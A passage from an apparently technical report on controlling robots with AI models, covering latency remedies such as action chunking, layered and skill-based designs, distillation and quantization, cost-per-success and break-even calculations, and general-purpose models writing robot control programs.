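A language model produces its output one token at a time, which suits text better than movement. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per movement, or 700 for a chunk of 50 movements. At one token per number and VLA-0's pace of about 30 ms per token on the Jetson AGX Thor, the chunk would take about 21 seconds.

One remedy is to compress the chunk of movements. Neighbouring movements in a smooth reach are almost the same, so a few numbers can describe the whole curve. Physical Intelligence's FAST tokenizer converts a chunk into these numbers, rounds away the tiny components and gives each common pattern a single token. Ai2 has published an open version, trained on its own data. The model still has to produce the remaining tokens one after another. Figure, the humanoid robot company, argues that token schemes scale badly to humanoids, which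 have far more joints to command than an arm with a simple gripper.

Another remedy is to produce all the tokens at once. The smallest policy in *MolmoB0T*, MolmoBot-SPOC, divides each quantity into 256 levels and predicts every number in a 16-movement chunk in parallel. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, it would predict the chunk's 128 numbers in one pass instead of 128.

Most recent VLAs produce the final movement with a small action network attached to the large model, rather than as tokens. In MolmoAct 2, for example, the large model processes the images and the instruction once and stores its intermediate results. The action network uses those results at every refinement step, so only the small network runs repeatedly.

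MolmoAct, the VLA that the Claude models supervised in Anthropic's July tests, took 6.7 seconds per call on an NVIDIA H100, while MolmoAct 2 takes 0.18 seconds on the same type of chip. Its success rate on LIBERO also rose by about 10.6 percentage points, to 97.2%, but the action network accounts for only part of that improvement, because Ai2 also used a stronger vision-language model and more than 30 times as much robot data.

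The MolmoAct 2-Think variant estimates the depth of parts of the scene before it acts, mainly where the image has changed, to save time. It still takes 0.79 seconds per call, more than four times as long as the standard version. It scores 98.1% on LIBERO, 0.9 points higher than the standard version. That gain is too small to justify the delay when the target is moving, although it might be worthwhile when the robot is handling still objects on a table.

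Producing the output faster does not reduce the time needed to read the input. Black and colleagues note that inference needs at least one pass through the network. They also expect the best vision-language-action models to get larger as robot datasets grow, which would offset some of the gains from faster chips.

### A slow model above a fast one

Even with an attached action network, the large model has to run for every chunk of actions. The two layers can instead run at different speeds, so the fast layer never waits for the slow one.

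Figure's *Helix* describes such a system for a humanoid's upper body. Seven to nine times a second, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes the camera images and the instruction, then writes a list of numbers representing what the robot should be doing to shared memory. A second network, with 80 million parameters, reads the latest list along with newer camera images and sends commands for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Each network runs on its own low-power chip inside the robot.

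The large network's output is always slightly out of date when the small network uses it. To prepare for this, Figure's engineers trained the two networks on images from different moments, separated by the same delay as on the robot. They trained both networks together on about 500 hours of demonstrations.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extended the design to the whole body by adding a third network for balance:

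| Layer | Size | Rate | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 billion parameters (first Helix) | 7 to 9 Hz (first Helix) | Understands the scene and the instruction |
| System 1 | 80 million parameters (first Helix) | 200 Hz | Turns sensor readings into joint targets |
| System 0 | 10 million parameters (Helix 02) | 1,000 Hz | Keeps balance and tracks the joint targets |

System 0 learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and from practice in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. With all three layers running, a robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher without help, completing 61 actions in four minutes. This was a single filmed run, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

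Making a model faster also does not make it generalise. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), Figure reported in September that pretraining on Index, its large robot dataset, raised success from 9% to 56% in tests where the robots had no training specific to the homes or objects. The robots had trained on the tasks themselves, and the architecture and task data were the same with and without pretraining. The newer model, Helix 2.5, still took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

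Nvidia and Google DeepMind both adopted two-layer designs in March 2025. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, a vision-language model runs at 10 Hz and an action network produces movements at 120 Hz. In Google's first Gemini Robotics, the large model ran in the cloud and responded in under 160 ms, and a small decoder on the robot turned its output into movements. The total delay was about 250 ms, but the system produced actions in chunks of several at a time, which brought the control rate to 50 Hz. A cloud connection need not make a robot slow if the company that owns the model can redesign it for the purpose.

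Black and colleagues mention two drawbacks of such designs. The fast layer has to be small, which limits what it can learn, and the whole system needs its own training method.

A general-purpose model can also supervise a VLA, but then the speed depends on whether the VLA has to wait. In the Galbot team's tests, the VLA, π0.5, had to wait for Astra. It proposed 50 movements at a time, and Astra either approved up to 15 of them or replaced them with a correction of up to five. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the combination succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%) at ten RoboDojo tasks, compared with 13 (26%) for Astra alone. Published results for π0.5 alone work out at about 16% on the same mix of tasks. π0.5 supplied about 86% of the combination's movements.

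The combination was more skilful, but Astra still had to answer often. An episode averaged 855 movements, so Astra had to give at least 57 answers, which would take at least half an hour at 32 seconds each. On the team's household tasks in the RoboCasa benchmark, the combination made a median of 108 requests to Astra per episode, compared with 85 when Astra worked alone.

A fast layer also doesn't help if it performs the task poorly. On RoboLab, for which π0.5 had no specific training, Astra did slightly better alone than with π0.5. With simulated five-fingered hands, where π0.5 had trained on 100 demonstrations per task, the combination scored 62 out of 100, compared with 44 for π0.5 alone and 17 for Astra alone.

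### Calling a library of skills

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), at Caltech and Stanford, removed the VLA between the large model and the robot. In *HomeBody*, Astra controls a Unitree G1 humanoid by calling five skills: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer and pick from a drawer. Each skill takes a target from Astra, runs on its own and reports the result. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines itself up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards. If an attempt fails, the skill can try again without a new instruction from Astra.

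HomeBody also compensates for the robot's narrow view. Before any task, the robot explores the room, and Astra chooses where it goes. The system records video, laser scans and joint positions, which Astra uses to build a 3D model of the room. When someone asked for their medicine, which was out of sight, HomeBody used stored images to work out which drawer it was in, and the robot fetched it.

The skills handle quick corrections, so Astra's slowness greatly delays tasks but doesn't make the robot fall over. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) noted that the tasks took a long time and that the videos were heavily sped up. Huh and colleagues show two tasks in one kitchen and give no success rates. The robot can do only what its skills cover, so it cannot rummage through a cupboard, for example.

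The Galbot team's results show how much ready-made movements can help. When Astra chose from a fixed set of navigation moves, it followed spoken-style route instructions in 92% of 50 simulated episodes and did better than the specialised navigation policies. But it never completed an obstacle course on which it had to generate a humanoid's detailed body movements. The tasks differ, so the gap does not measure the value of ready-made movements alone, but the failures came from the part of the job that such movements would have handled.

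### Fitting the model on the robot

A model that runs on the robot avoids network delay and keeps working when the connection drops. To fit on the robot's computer, it has to be smaller, run fewer steps or use less memory per parameter.

Distillation can make a model smaller or reduce the number of steps it needs. The usual version trains a much smaller student network to imitate the original, or teacher. Another version keeps the network the same size but trains it to reach the same result in one or a few refinement steps instead of many. Google used a distilled model for the cloud part of Gemini Robotics, which helped bring its response time down from seconds. A smaller student can hold less of the teacher's broad knowledge, so distillation works best when the robot has a limited set of jobs.

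The teacher can be ordinary planning software instead of a neural network. *MolmoB0T* used such software to generate 1.7 million demonstrations in simulation. The planner tried grips and paths until one succeeded, and the policies learned to produce such movements directly from camera images. In 120 real pick-and-place trials, the main policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, against 39.2% for π0.5, even though it was trained without any data from real robots. The main policy is built on a model with about 4 billion parameters, while MolmoBot-SPOC, the version meant for on-board computers, has 108 million trainable parameters.

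A team could also use Astra as a teacher by running it in simulation, where its slowness does no harm, and training a small policy on its successful attempts. But the small policy would learn only what Astra can do. RoboDojo's tube insertion task, for example, would yield no successful attempts to copy. For some jobs, it is simpler to have the model write a control program in advance. Carmakers also use distillation, under much tighter time limits.

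Lower-precision arithmetic shrinks a model without changing its design. Computers usually store each parameter of a trained model in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes. They take 7 gigabytes at 8 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits. The chip then has less data to move, which often makes the model faster, but rounding makes its outputs slightly less accurate. An error too small to change a word in a sentence could matter when a gripper has to be positioned to within a millimetre.

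Compressing a model does not always make it faster. In tests of OpenVLA in 2024, a 4-bit version did about as well as the 16-bit one while using less than half the memory. An 8-bit version did much worse, because it ran more slowly on the chip used in the tests and the arm's motion no longer resembled the training data. Engineers therefore have to time a compressed model on the on-board computer and then test it on the robot.

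### What works without access to the weights

Anyone can apply these methods to an open model such as MolmoAct 2. For a model available only over the internet, the choice is narrower:

| Method | What it requires | Possible with Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Action chunks | A harness that accepts several targets per answer | Yes |
| Computing ahead | A harness that sends the next request early | Yes |
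| Real-time chunking | Control over each refinement step inside the model | No |
| Compressed tokens or an action network | Further training | No |
| Layers joined by a string of numbers, as in Helix | Training the layers to work together | No |
| Layers joined by words or skill calls, as in HomeBody | A set of working skills | Yes |
| Distillation into a small policy | Recordings of successful attempts | Yes, if the provider's terms allow it |
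| Lower-precision arithmetic | The weights | Only by the provider |

Astra can compute its next answer while the robot is still moving, but this saves little time when each answer produces only a short movement. If the robot moves for two seconds and the model takes 32 seconds to answer, overlapping the two cuts the cycle from 34 seconds to 32. With GPT-6.2 Astra's ten-second answers, the cycle falls from 12 seconds to ten.

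The saving is much greater with skills that last longer. If a robot takes ten seconds to walk across a kitchen and the model needs ten seconds to choose the next skill, doing both at once halves the total time. However, the model then has to choose before it knows whether the robot arrived. This is reasonable for walking to a counter, where a wrong guess wastes one answer, but riskier for picking up a glass, because the robot might carry an empty gripper to the shelf while the glass lies on the floor.

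## What does each kind of controller cost to build and to run?

A general-purpose model needs little preparation for a new job, but most of the bills reported between September and November 2026 were between $1 and $12 per attempt. A specialised controller running on the robot's own computer costs a fraction of a cent per attempt, but someone has to build it first and often rebuild it when the job changes. The choice therefore depends mostly on how often the robot will repeat the same job. Under the assumptions below, the specialised controller becomes cheaper after about 100 repetitions of a household chore or 25,000 of a simple factory task.

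The model prices and bills in this section come from published sources. Labour, hardware and electricity prices vary a lot by place, so the calculations use these assumed figures:

| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Operator or factory worker | $30 an hour |
| Robotics engineer | $100 an hour |
| On-board computer able to run a VLA | $3,500, drawing 100 watts |
| Electricity | 15 cents per kilowatt-hour |
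| Rented data-centre chip | $3 an hour |

### What a cloud model charges

Providers charge by the token, and they convert camera images into tokens too. OpenAI adds up three charges for each call:

cost of a call = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Cached input is material the provider has kept from an earlier call, which is much cheaper to use again. The cost of an attempt is the sum over all its calls. OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* list these standard prices per million tokens:

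| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |

Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra moves a cup to a shelf in 30 calls, and that each call sends three camera images of 1,000 tokens each and 500 tokens of text about the task and the arm. Suppose also that the model outputs 500 tokens per call, including its reasoning. Each call then costs 2.8 cents for input and 2 cents for output, so 30 calls cost $1.44.

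That price covers calls that include no history of the attempt. The model keeps nothing between calls, so if its next action should take a failed grasp into account, the harness has to resend the earlier images and answers. Each turn adds 4,000 tokens, so the input grows from 3,500 tokens on the first call to 119,500 on the thirtieth.

| What the harness sends with each call | Input | Output | Total for 30 calls |
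|---|---|---|---|
| Current images only | $0.84 | $0.60 | $1.44 |
| Current images and the last two turns, no cache | $2.66 | $0.60 | $3.26 |
| Everything so far, no cache | $14.76 | $0.60 | $15.36 |
| Everything so far, with a cache | $1.89 | $0.60 | $2.49 |

Without a cache, images account for almost three-quarters of the $15.36, because each one is billed again on every later call. The cost grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so an attempt with 60 calls would cost about $60.

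Even with OpenAI's charge of $10 per million tokens for storing new material for 30 minutes, the cached version costs less than sending only the last two turns. A cache works only if the start of the input stays the same, and a harness that drops the oldest images on every turn keeps changing it. Keeping the full history can therefore save money as well as help the model on tasks that depend on earlier events. Claude Fable 5.2's cheaper cached input would take another 35 cents off this example if its other charges were the same.

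OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price once a call exceeds 272,000 tokens, which this example would reach on its 69th call. Astra made a median of 85 requests per episode when it worked alone on the Galbot team's household tasks, so a harness for such tasks would have to summarise or discard some of the history to avoid the higher price.

Making fewer calls is usually the cheapest way to reduce the bill. If Astra chose ten ready-made skills instead of 30 gripper positions, the attempt would cost about 48 cents without history. Adding a VLA does not always save money, though, and in the Galbot team's household tests it increased the number of requests.

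### What the reported bills come to

The lowest published costs come from the September test by Robocurve, an independent start-up that evaluates robots. GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.94 per attempt at putting a block in a bowl and took 2.5 minutes on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $2.12 and took 6.8 minutes (Blanco, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra robots*). Robocurve allowed at most 20 calls per attempt, so Astra cost at least 4.7 cents per call, close to the 4.8 cents in the example above.

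In October, Toropov put the cost of using Astra to control Toloka's two-armed robot at about $5 per episode. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives November figures for RoboDojo-RC, the real-robot version of RoboDojo. The leading general-purpose model succeeded in about one in ten attempts at the benchmark's hardest tasks and used about $115 in tokens per completed task, which implies about $11.50 per attempt.

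Dividing by the success rate changes the order of these tests:

| Test | Model | Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block in bowl (Robocurve) | GPT-6 Astra | $0.94 | 19 of 20 | $0.99 |
| Puzzle piece (Robocurve) | GPT-6 Astra | $1.36 | 2 of 20 | $13.60 |
| Puzzle piece (Robocurve) | Claude Fable 5.1 | $2.18 | 2 of 20 | $21.80 |
| Choosing an object and container (Toloka) | GPT-6 Astra | About $5 | 18 of 20 | About $5.60 |
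| Hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks (Playground) | Leading general-purpose model | About $11.50 | About 1 in 10 | About $115 |

An attempt at the puzzle cost less than a Toloka episode, but a success cost more than twice as much. The puzzle figures are very uncertain because Astra succeeded in only two of 20 attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, which puts the cost per success between about $4 and $110.

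The table leaves out Fable 5.1's block task because Blanco gives a success rate only for the older Fable 5, which succeeded once in 20 attempts. That rate would put Fable 5.1's cost per success at $42, which could be far too high. The comparison between the two companies' models has other weaknesses. Robocurve tested Astra two days after the others, and the person who scored the attempts knew which model was running. Blanco warns that the reported cost for Astra may be too high.

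In SenseTime's October study, a single task, putting a pen in a holder, cost about $55 and took more than four hours.

Letting a model retry within an attempt can lower the cost per success. Allowing Astra up to ten times the usual number of movements roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, so its cost per success would fall only if the average cost per attempt rose less than threefold. The cost could easily rise more than that if the harness resends its history without a cache.

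A weaker model can also be cheaper per success. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, and it succeeded in 41 of 100 episodes in Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test, compared with 61 for Astra. If both used the same number of tokens as in the cup example, a success would cost about $1.50 with Sol and $4.10 with Astra. Sol fails more often, however, so the saving disappears if each failure breaks a glass.

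### The cost of waiting and of failure

Token bills don't include the cost of supervising the robot. An operator who stands by with an emergency stop, as in SenseTime's physical tests, costs 50 cents a minute. Supervising Robocurve's 2.5-minute attempt costs $1.25, more than its tokens. Supervising the four-hour pen task would cost over $120, about twice the model's bill.

Customers can pay for faster answers. Anthropic charges twice the standard price for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast. In the cup example, if the 30 answers take ten seconds each, the faster mode saves up to three minutes, or $1.50 of the operator's time, but adds about $2 to the bill. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. OpenAI also offers discounts of 30% and 40% on background requests, but it may take two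 or eight hours to answer them. Those discounts are useful for writing code or planning the next day's work, but the delay is too long for controlling an arm.

Slow robots can partly compensate by working longer hours. The Epoch AI survey by Rivière and Denain describes robots as typically three to ten times slower than people and argues that a 20-hour working day makes up for this. It mostly does at the fast end of that range, where a robot three times slower than a person does about 83% of a worker's eight-hour output in 20 hours. A robot ten times slower does 25%. Assuming a person takes five seconds to put a block in a bowl, Astra was 30 times slower in September and would do about 8%.

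The simple cost per success leaves out the cost of cleaning up after failures. On average, each success comes with (1 − p) ÷ p failures, where p is the success rate. If every failure costs an extra amount d, the full formula is:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ p + d × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose each attempt costs $1 and each failure breaks a $5 cup. At a 90% success rate, each success costs on average $1.11 in attempts and $0.56 in broken cups. At 50%, it costs $2 in attempts and $5 in cups.

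### What an on-board controller costs per attempt

A controller on the robot has no charge per call. Its running cost is the price of the computer spread over its working life, plus electricity:

cost per hour = computer price ÷ working hours + power × electricity price

A $3,500 computer that works for 20,000 hours costs 17.5 cents an hour. If it draws 100 watts, electricity adds 1.5 cents an hour, bringing the total to 19 cents. If the robot makes an attempt every 20 seconds, each attempt costs about a tenth of a cent, roughly a thousandth of the price of each Astra attempt in the Robocurve test.

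That figure assumes the robot is kept busy. A household robot that works one hour a day for three years uses its computer for only about 1,100 hours, so the same computer costs $3.20 an hour and each attempt costs about 1.8 cents. A cloud model costs nothing while the robot is idle, so the cost gap is smaller for robots that rarely work. But 1.8 cents is still about a fiftieth of the cost of the cheapest reported Astra attempt.

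A company could also rent a data-centre chip to run a VLA. At $3 an hour, the chip costs 1.7 cents per 20-second attempt if it serves one robot. Each VLA call takes about 85 ms in *FreshVLA*, so at one call a second the chip would be idle more than 90% of the time. In principle ten robots could share it, though their requests would sometimes have to wait.

On a battery-powered robot, the computer also shortens the time the robot can work between charges. Suppose a robot has a 1,000 watt-hour battery and its motors draw 400 watts. It runs for two and a half hours without the computer and two hours with it. If recharging takes an hour, the owner needs about 7% more robots to do the same work. For a $50,000 robot with a 20,000-hour life, that adds about 18 cents an hour, as much as the computer itself costs. A robot arm plugged into the wall avoids this cost.

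A robot controlled by a cloud model still needs an on-board computer to run software that works when the connection drops. For an arm that can simply stop, that computer can be very cheap. In *Getting out of the way*, Bercik (2026) ran a hobby arm from a spare eight-year-old Raspberry Pi 3, a pocket-sized computer. The ready-assembled arm kit cost $415, and the extra camera was a $50 webcam.

### What it costs to build a controller

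Building a learned policy starts with demonstrations. GeekRadar's *ASRock's robotics kit spends 28 demonstrations on one red cube* (2026) describes the first lesson for a training kit with two arms, cameras and a small computer. The operator records 30 moves of the same cube and keeps 28. Each time, the cube starts at a different position on the mat and ends in the same marked area.

If each recording takes two minutes, including putting everything back (assumed), a demonstration costs $1 of an operator's time. The cube lesson then costs $30. Larger efforts cost more:

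| Data | Amount | Operators' wages |
|---|---|---|
| ASRock's cube lesson | 30 recordings | $30 |
| One new task for OpenVLA | 50 to 100 recordings | $50 to $100 |
| The gift-box tasks in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, if people had recorded the runs | 1,000 recordings | $1,000 |
| Figure's first Helix | About 500 hours | $15,000 |
| Toyota's pretraining data | About 1,700 hours | $51,000 |

The wages in the last two rows are low estimates because they cover only recording time, but they are spread over many tasks. Toyota's fine-tuned model needed a third to a fifth as many demonstrations as a specialist, which would save about $700 on a task where the specialist needs 1,000. A company that recorded the pretraining data itself would need around 70 such tasks to recover the $51,000. A company that starts from a free, openly available VLA gets this kind of saving from its first task.

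The computing for fine-tuning is comparatively cheap, at $30 for an assumed ten hours on a rented chip. But fine-tuning is mostly limited to open models because OpenAI has closed it to new customers, so a company adapting Astra has to rely on the prompt and the harness.

Engineers' time usually costs more than either. If Toropov's "several engineers for several months" means three engineers for three months, at 160 hours a month each and $100 an hour, a traditional pipeline costs $144,000 in engineers' time. The two evenings that one engineer spent directing Astra, at four hours each, cost $800. The quick version omits many awkward shapes and rare cases, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

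A general-purpose model also takes work to set up. Someone has to connect the cameras, calibrate the arm, write the description of the robot and set limits on speed and force. Bercik, a software developer new to robotics, spent the first few hours using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running Astra, to set up the old computer as a controller. Much of the later work went into software that cuts power when a motor is overloaded. Toloka had to adjust its set-up for Astra's latency. Most of this work is needed only once per robot, whereas a learned policy often needs new data for every task.

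Testing is easy to leave out of a budget. To be 95% confident that a controller is at least 99% reliable, a team needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. A specialised controller that takes 20 seconds per attempt would finish these in less than two hours. At Robocurve's September pace and price, Astra would need 12.5 hours and about $280 in tokens, plus $375 for the operator. A model as unreliable as Astra was on the puzzle piece would fail within the first few attempts, so testing it would cost little.

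### Working out the break-even point

Let F be the extra cost of building the specialised controller, beyond whatever it costs to set up the general-purpose model. Let c_g be the running cost per success of the general-purpose model and c_s that of the specialised controller. After n successful tasks, the two options cost:

general-purpose model: n × c_g

specialised controller: F + n × c_s

Setting these equal and solving for n gives the break-even number of tasks:

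n = F ÷ (c_g − c_s)

The specialised controller is cheaper than the general-purpose model only above n. If it costs as much per success as the general-purpose model, perhaps because it often fails and breaks things, it never recovers its building cost.

Since c_s is usually tiny, n is roughly F divided by the price of one success with the general-purpose model:

| Cost per success with the general-purpose model | F = $580 | F = $25,000 | F = $144,000 |
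|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (block in bowl) | 580 | 25,000 | 144,000 |
| $5.60 (Toloka's harder test) | 104 | 4,500 | 26,000 |
| $115 (hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks) | 5 | 220 | 1,250 |

Specialised controllers look attractive very quickly on hard tasks, because a general-purpose model's failed attempts cost so much. But hard tasks usually need more demonstrations and engineering, so a project with one is more likely to fall in the table's right-hand columns. The table also assumes that someone can build a specialised controller that works, which is uncertain for some household jobs.

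### A factory

Suppose a factory wants a robot to put a part in a tray. The calculation uses GPT-6 Astra's block-in-bowl results for the general-purpose model. For the specialised controller, it assumes a 99% success rate, 20 seconds per attempt and a building cost of $25,000, which covers 200 hours of engineering, 100 hours of recording and testing, and $2,000 for computing and parts. A worker takes one minute to fix each failure, at a cost of 50 cents.

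| | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.94 (reported) | $0.001 (assumed) |
| Success rate | 95% (reported) | 99% (assumed) |
| Cost per success, including failures | $1.02 | $0.006 |

The break-even number is 25,000 ÷ (1.016 − 0.006), or about 24,800 parts. A specialised robot places about 3,560 parts in a 20-hour day, so it breaks even in a week. With a traditional pipeline costing $144,000, breaking even takes 40 days. If a failed attempt destroys a $20 part instead of wasting a minute of work, the break-even number for the $25,000 controller falls to about 13,600, because Astra fails five times as often.

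Astra would also be too slow. At 2.5 minutes per attempt, one robot places about 456 parts a day, so a site that handles 10,000 a day would need 22 robots instead of three specialised ones. The extra robots would probably cost more than the $25,000.

If the product changes after 2,000 parts, Astra is cheaper than the specialised controller, at about $2,030 for the batch compared with about $25,000. But a person who places a part every five seconds costs 4 cents per part, or $83 for the whole batch. At current prices, the main alternative to a general-purpose model in a short factory run is a human worker, who is far cheaper. With a building cost of $25,000, the specialised controller needs about 700,000 parts, or roughly 200 days of work, to become cheaper than the same worker, before counting the price of the robot.

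A general-purpose model makes more sense where getting a person to the work is expensive. If a technician needs half an hour to put on protective clothing and enter a contaminated room, moving ten samples costs about $15 in wages. A robot already in the room could move them for about $10 in tokens, if the job is as easy as putting a block in a bowl and dropping a sample does no harm.

### A household

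Suppose a person who has trouble walking wants a robot to pick out one object from several and put it in the right container. This is close to Toloka's harder test, so each success with Astra costs about $5.60. A specialised controller would cost $580 to build, assuming 50 demonstrations recorded in the home ($50), five hours of an engineer's time ($500) and ten hours of fine-tuning on a rented chip ($30). If it also succeeds 90% of the time and runs on a lightly used on-board computer, each success then costs about 2 cents.

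Doing the chore once costs about $5.60 with Astra and $580 with the specialised policy. The costs are equal after about 105 repetitions, which takes 15 weeks for a daily chore or two years for a weekly one. Households rarely leave things in place that long. If new furniture or different objects mean the policy has to be retrained every two months, it does a daily chore about 60 times between retrainings, and Astra stays cheaper, at about $333 against $580.

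If the owner buys the on-board computer only for this chore, its $3,500 price belongs in F, and the break-even point rises to more than 700 repetitions, or two years of daily use. The computer adds almost nothing to the cost if the robot needs it anyway for balance or navigation.

A manufacturer can spread the cost of building a skill over many homes. If it spends $100,000 and sells the skill to 1,000 households, each household's share is $100, and the skill is cheaper than Astra after 18 uses. This is the commercial case for VLAs pretrained on many homes, but it depends on the skill working in kitchens the company has never visited. If an engineer has to visit each home to adapt the skill, the $500 visit costs five times the household's share.

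Speed matters less in a home than in a factory. Rivière and Denain point out that a household robot could be five times slower than a person and lose none of its value if it works while the owner is out. But an operator standing by for ten minutes would add $5 per chore, almost doubling the cost, so the low price for a one-off job depends on the robot being safe to leave alone.

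## Can a general-purpose model write the narrow controller instead of doing the steering?

A general-purpose model can often build the narrow controller before the robot starts work, by writing a control program, training a small policy or producing training data. The controller then runs without the model. In a November 2026 study, programs written by a model succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on real robot arms, and one took only 2.6 hours to develop. But such a controller works only in the situations it was built for. Someone has to test it, and the model is needed again when the job changes.

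### From instruction to running program

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) follows this process for pushing a charger into a socket, a kind of task that general-purpose models mostly fail at when they steer. The model, which Li and colleagues identify as Claude Opus 5.5, worked as a coding agent.

The agent starts with the written task, images of the workspace, and functions for finding objects and moving the arms. It writes a program that sets the order of the actions, the geometry of the grasp and the insertion, and the gripper commands. Then it can revise the code, run it on the robot, try part of it in simulation, or ask for a demonstration, in which a person guides the robot's arms through the task by hand. The robot records video, the path of each arm, and the joint angles at important moments, such as when the plug is lined up above the socket. The agent turns these recordings into steps and numbers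 in the code.

People could reset the scene for the agent at most ten times. The researchers then froze the program and ran it 30 times. It still used the cameras to find the charger, but no person or model chose its movements.

The team developed the charger program under six different conditions:

| Help available to the agent | Successes in 30 trials | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 18 | 5.9 hours |
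| Advice and videos of a person's hands doing the task, on request | 22 | 3.8 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 16 | 7.2 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, on request | 26 | 3.7 hours |
| The same, plus simulation whenever the agent wanted it | 30 | 2.6 hours |
| Demonstrations at the start, then development in simulation only | 0 | 3.5 hours |

The program from the last row never reached the socket because it failed to grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera had no blind spot at close range. The agent had probably tuned its code to measurements the real camera could not supply. The team ran each condition only once, so smaller differences, such as 26 against 30 successes, may be luck.

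Across eight tasks, including some that need two arms, the frozen programs succeeded 92.1% of the time. They were not fast, with average running times between 0.97 and 2.27 minutes.

### How good are the programs?

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a team from Nvidia, Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had twelve models write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. Seven of the researchers wrote programs with the same functions and debugged them until they succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched that in one attempt, but the comparison favoured the humans because the models had no chance to debug.

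The models did best when given ready-made functions for whole steps, and worse when they had to build those steps from basic functions such as inverse kinematics. They improved when they could read the program's output and try again. Adding raw camera images between tries made the results worse, but adding written descriptions of what had changed in the scene helped.

Fu and colleagues built an improved agent, CaP-Agent0, that used such descriptions, a library of nine functions taken from successful programs, and several drafts of each program. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, but it could write new code during a trial, so the robot still had to wait for the model.

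Newer models have mostly closed the gap with human programmers. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0% on the CaP-X benchmark using little more than a terminal and the robot's standard software interface. It too worked during the trial, while the simulator was paused.

A harder test from November included GPT-6 Astra. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, used five simulated tasks that involve close contact, such as meshing gears and plugging in a USB-C connector. Each model wrote a program, then revised it twice after seeing how it performed. The scores are success rates on arrangements that the models had not practised on:

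| Author of the program | First version | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 82% | Not applicable |
| Claude Opus 5, high reasoning | 41% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% |

In September, Astra was the strongest model at steering robots directly, but here it was among the weakest at repairing its own programs. The first versions of its programs were about as good as Opus 5's. Astra reused the benchmark's expert functions and wrote only 4% to 7% of the lines itself, as did the other weak models, whereas Opus 5 wrote up to 24%. The best steering model is therefore not necessarily the best choice for a company that wants a written controller.

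Revising a program is hard because the mistake often comes well before the visible failure. In one task, a robot had to hang up a wrench. When Chen and colleagues told the agent only whether each attempt had succeeded, it kept changing the final reach, although the error was an earlier misjudgement of where the wrench's ring was. Success stayed at 7%. When they gave it the result of every step, success rose to 90%.

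An agent with no robotics features can also write the controller. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, gave simulated robot tasks to Anthropic's software-engineering agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, with no demonstrations. Their system, FAEA, wrote a script, ran it, checked the result and tried again, typically making two to 26 attempts per task. It solved 84.9% of tasks in LIBERO, 85.7% in ManiSkill3 and 96% in MetaWorld.

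These figures count tasks for which the agent eventually found a working script, not how often a finished controller succeeds. The agent also received the exact positions of the objects, which a real robot would have to estimate. Even so, it never solved ManiSkill3's peg insertion task. Tsui and colleagues spent about $150 on 70 ManiSkill3 trials, or roughly $2 each.

### Programs against learned policies

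Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered tasks. When the researchers swapped object positions, the two systems did about equally badly, succeeding 12% to 38% of the time. When they changed the goal, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 14% to 18% of the time and π0.5 almost never did.

That second result was misleading because, as Li and colleagues explain, the benchmark's software still gave the VLAs the old instruction but scored them on the new goal. With the right instruction, a version of π0.5 succeeded 11% to 61% of the time, depending on the task group. Newer programs still did better on average. Encore, which practises each task from 15 starting arrangements and then freezes its program, reached 96% on three of the four task groups.

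Learned policies still do better at some tasks. In *MobiAgent* (2026), CaP-X's programs reliably drove a mobile robot to objects but often failed to grasp them, while a trained policy did both well. That test had only ten trials per task.

Contact is less of a problem for a program than for a model that steers, because a program can read a force sensor and respond at once. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 wrote programs for a real arm with and without force readings. With the readings, the arm opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten attempts at each, compared with four for the drawer and one for the handle without them.

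### Training a small policy

When a movement is too intricate for a hand-written program, a general-purpose model can instead set up the training of a small neural network. The model writes the reward, a formula that scores each attempt, and the network learns from those scores in simulation.

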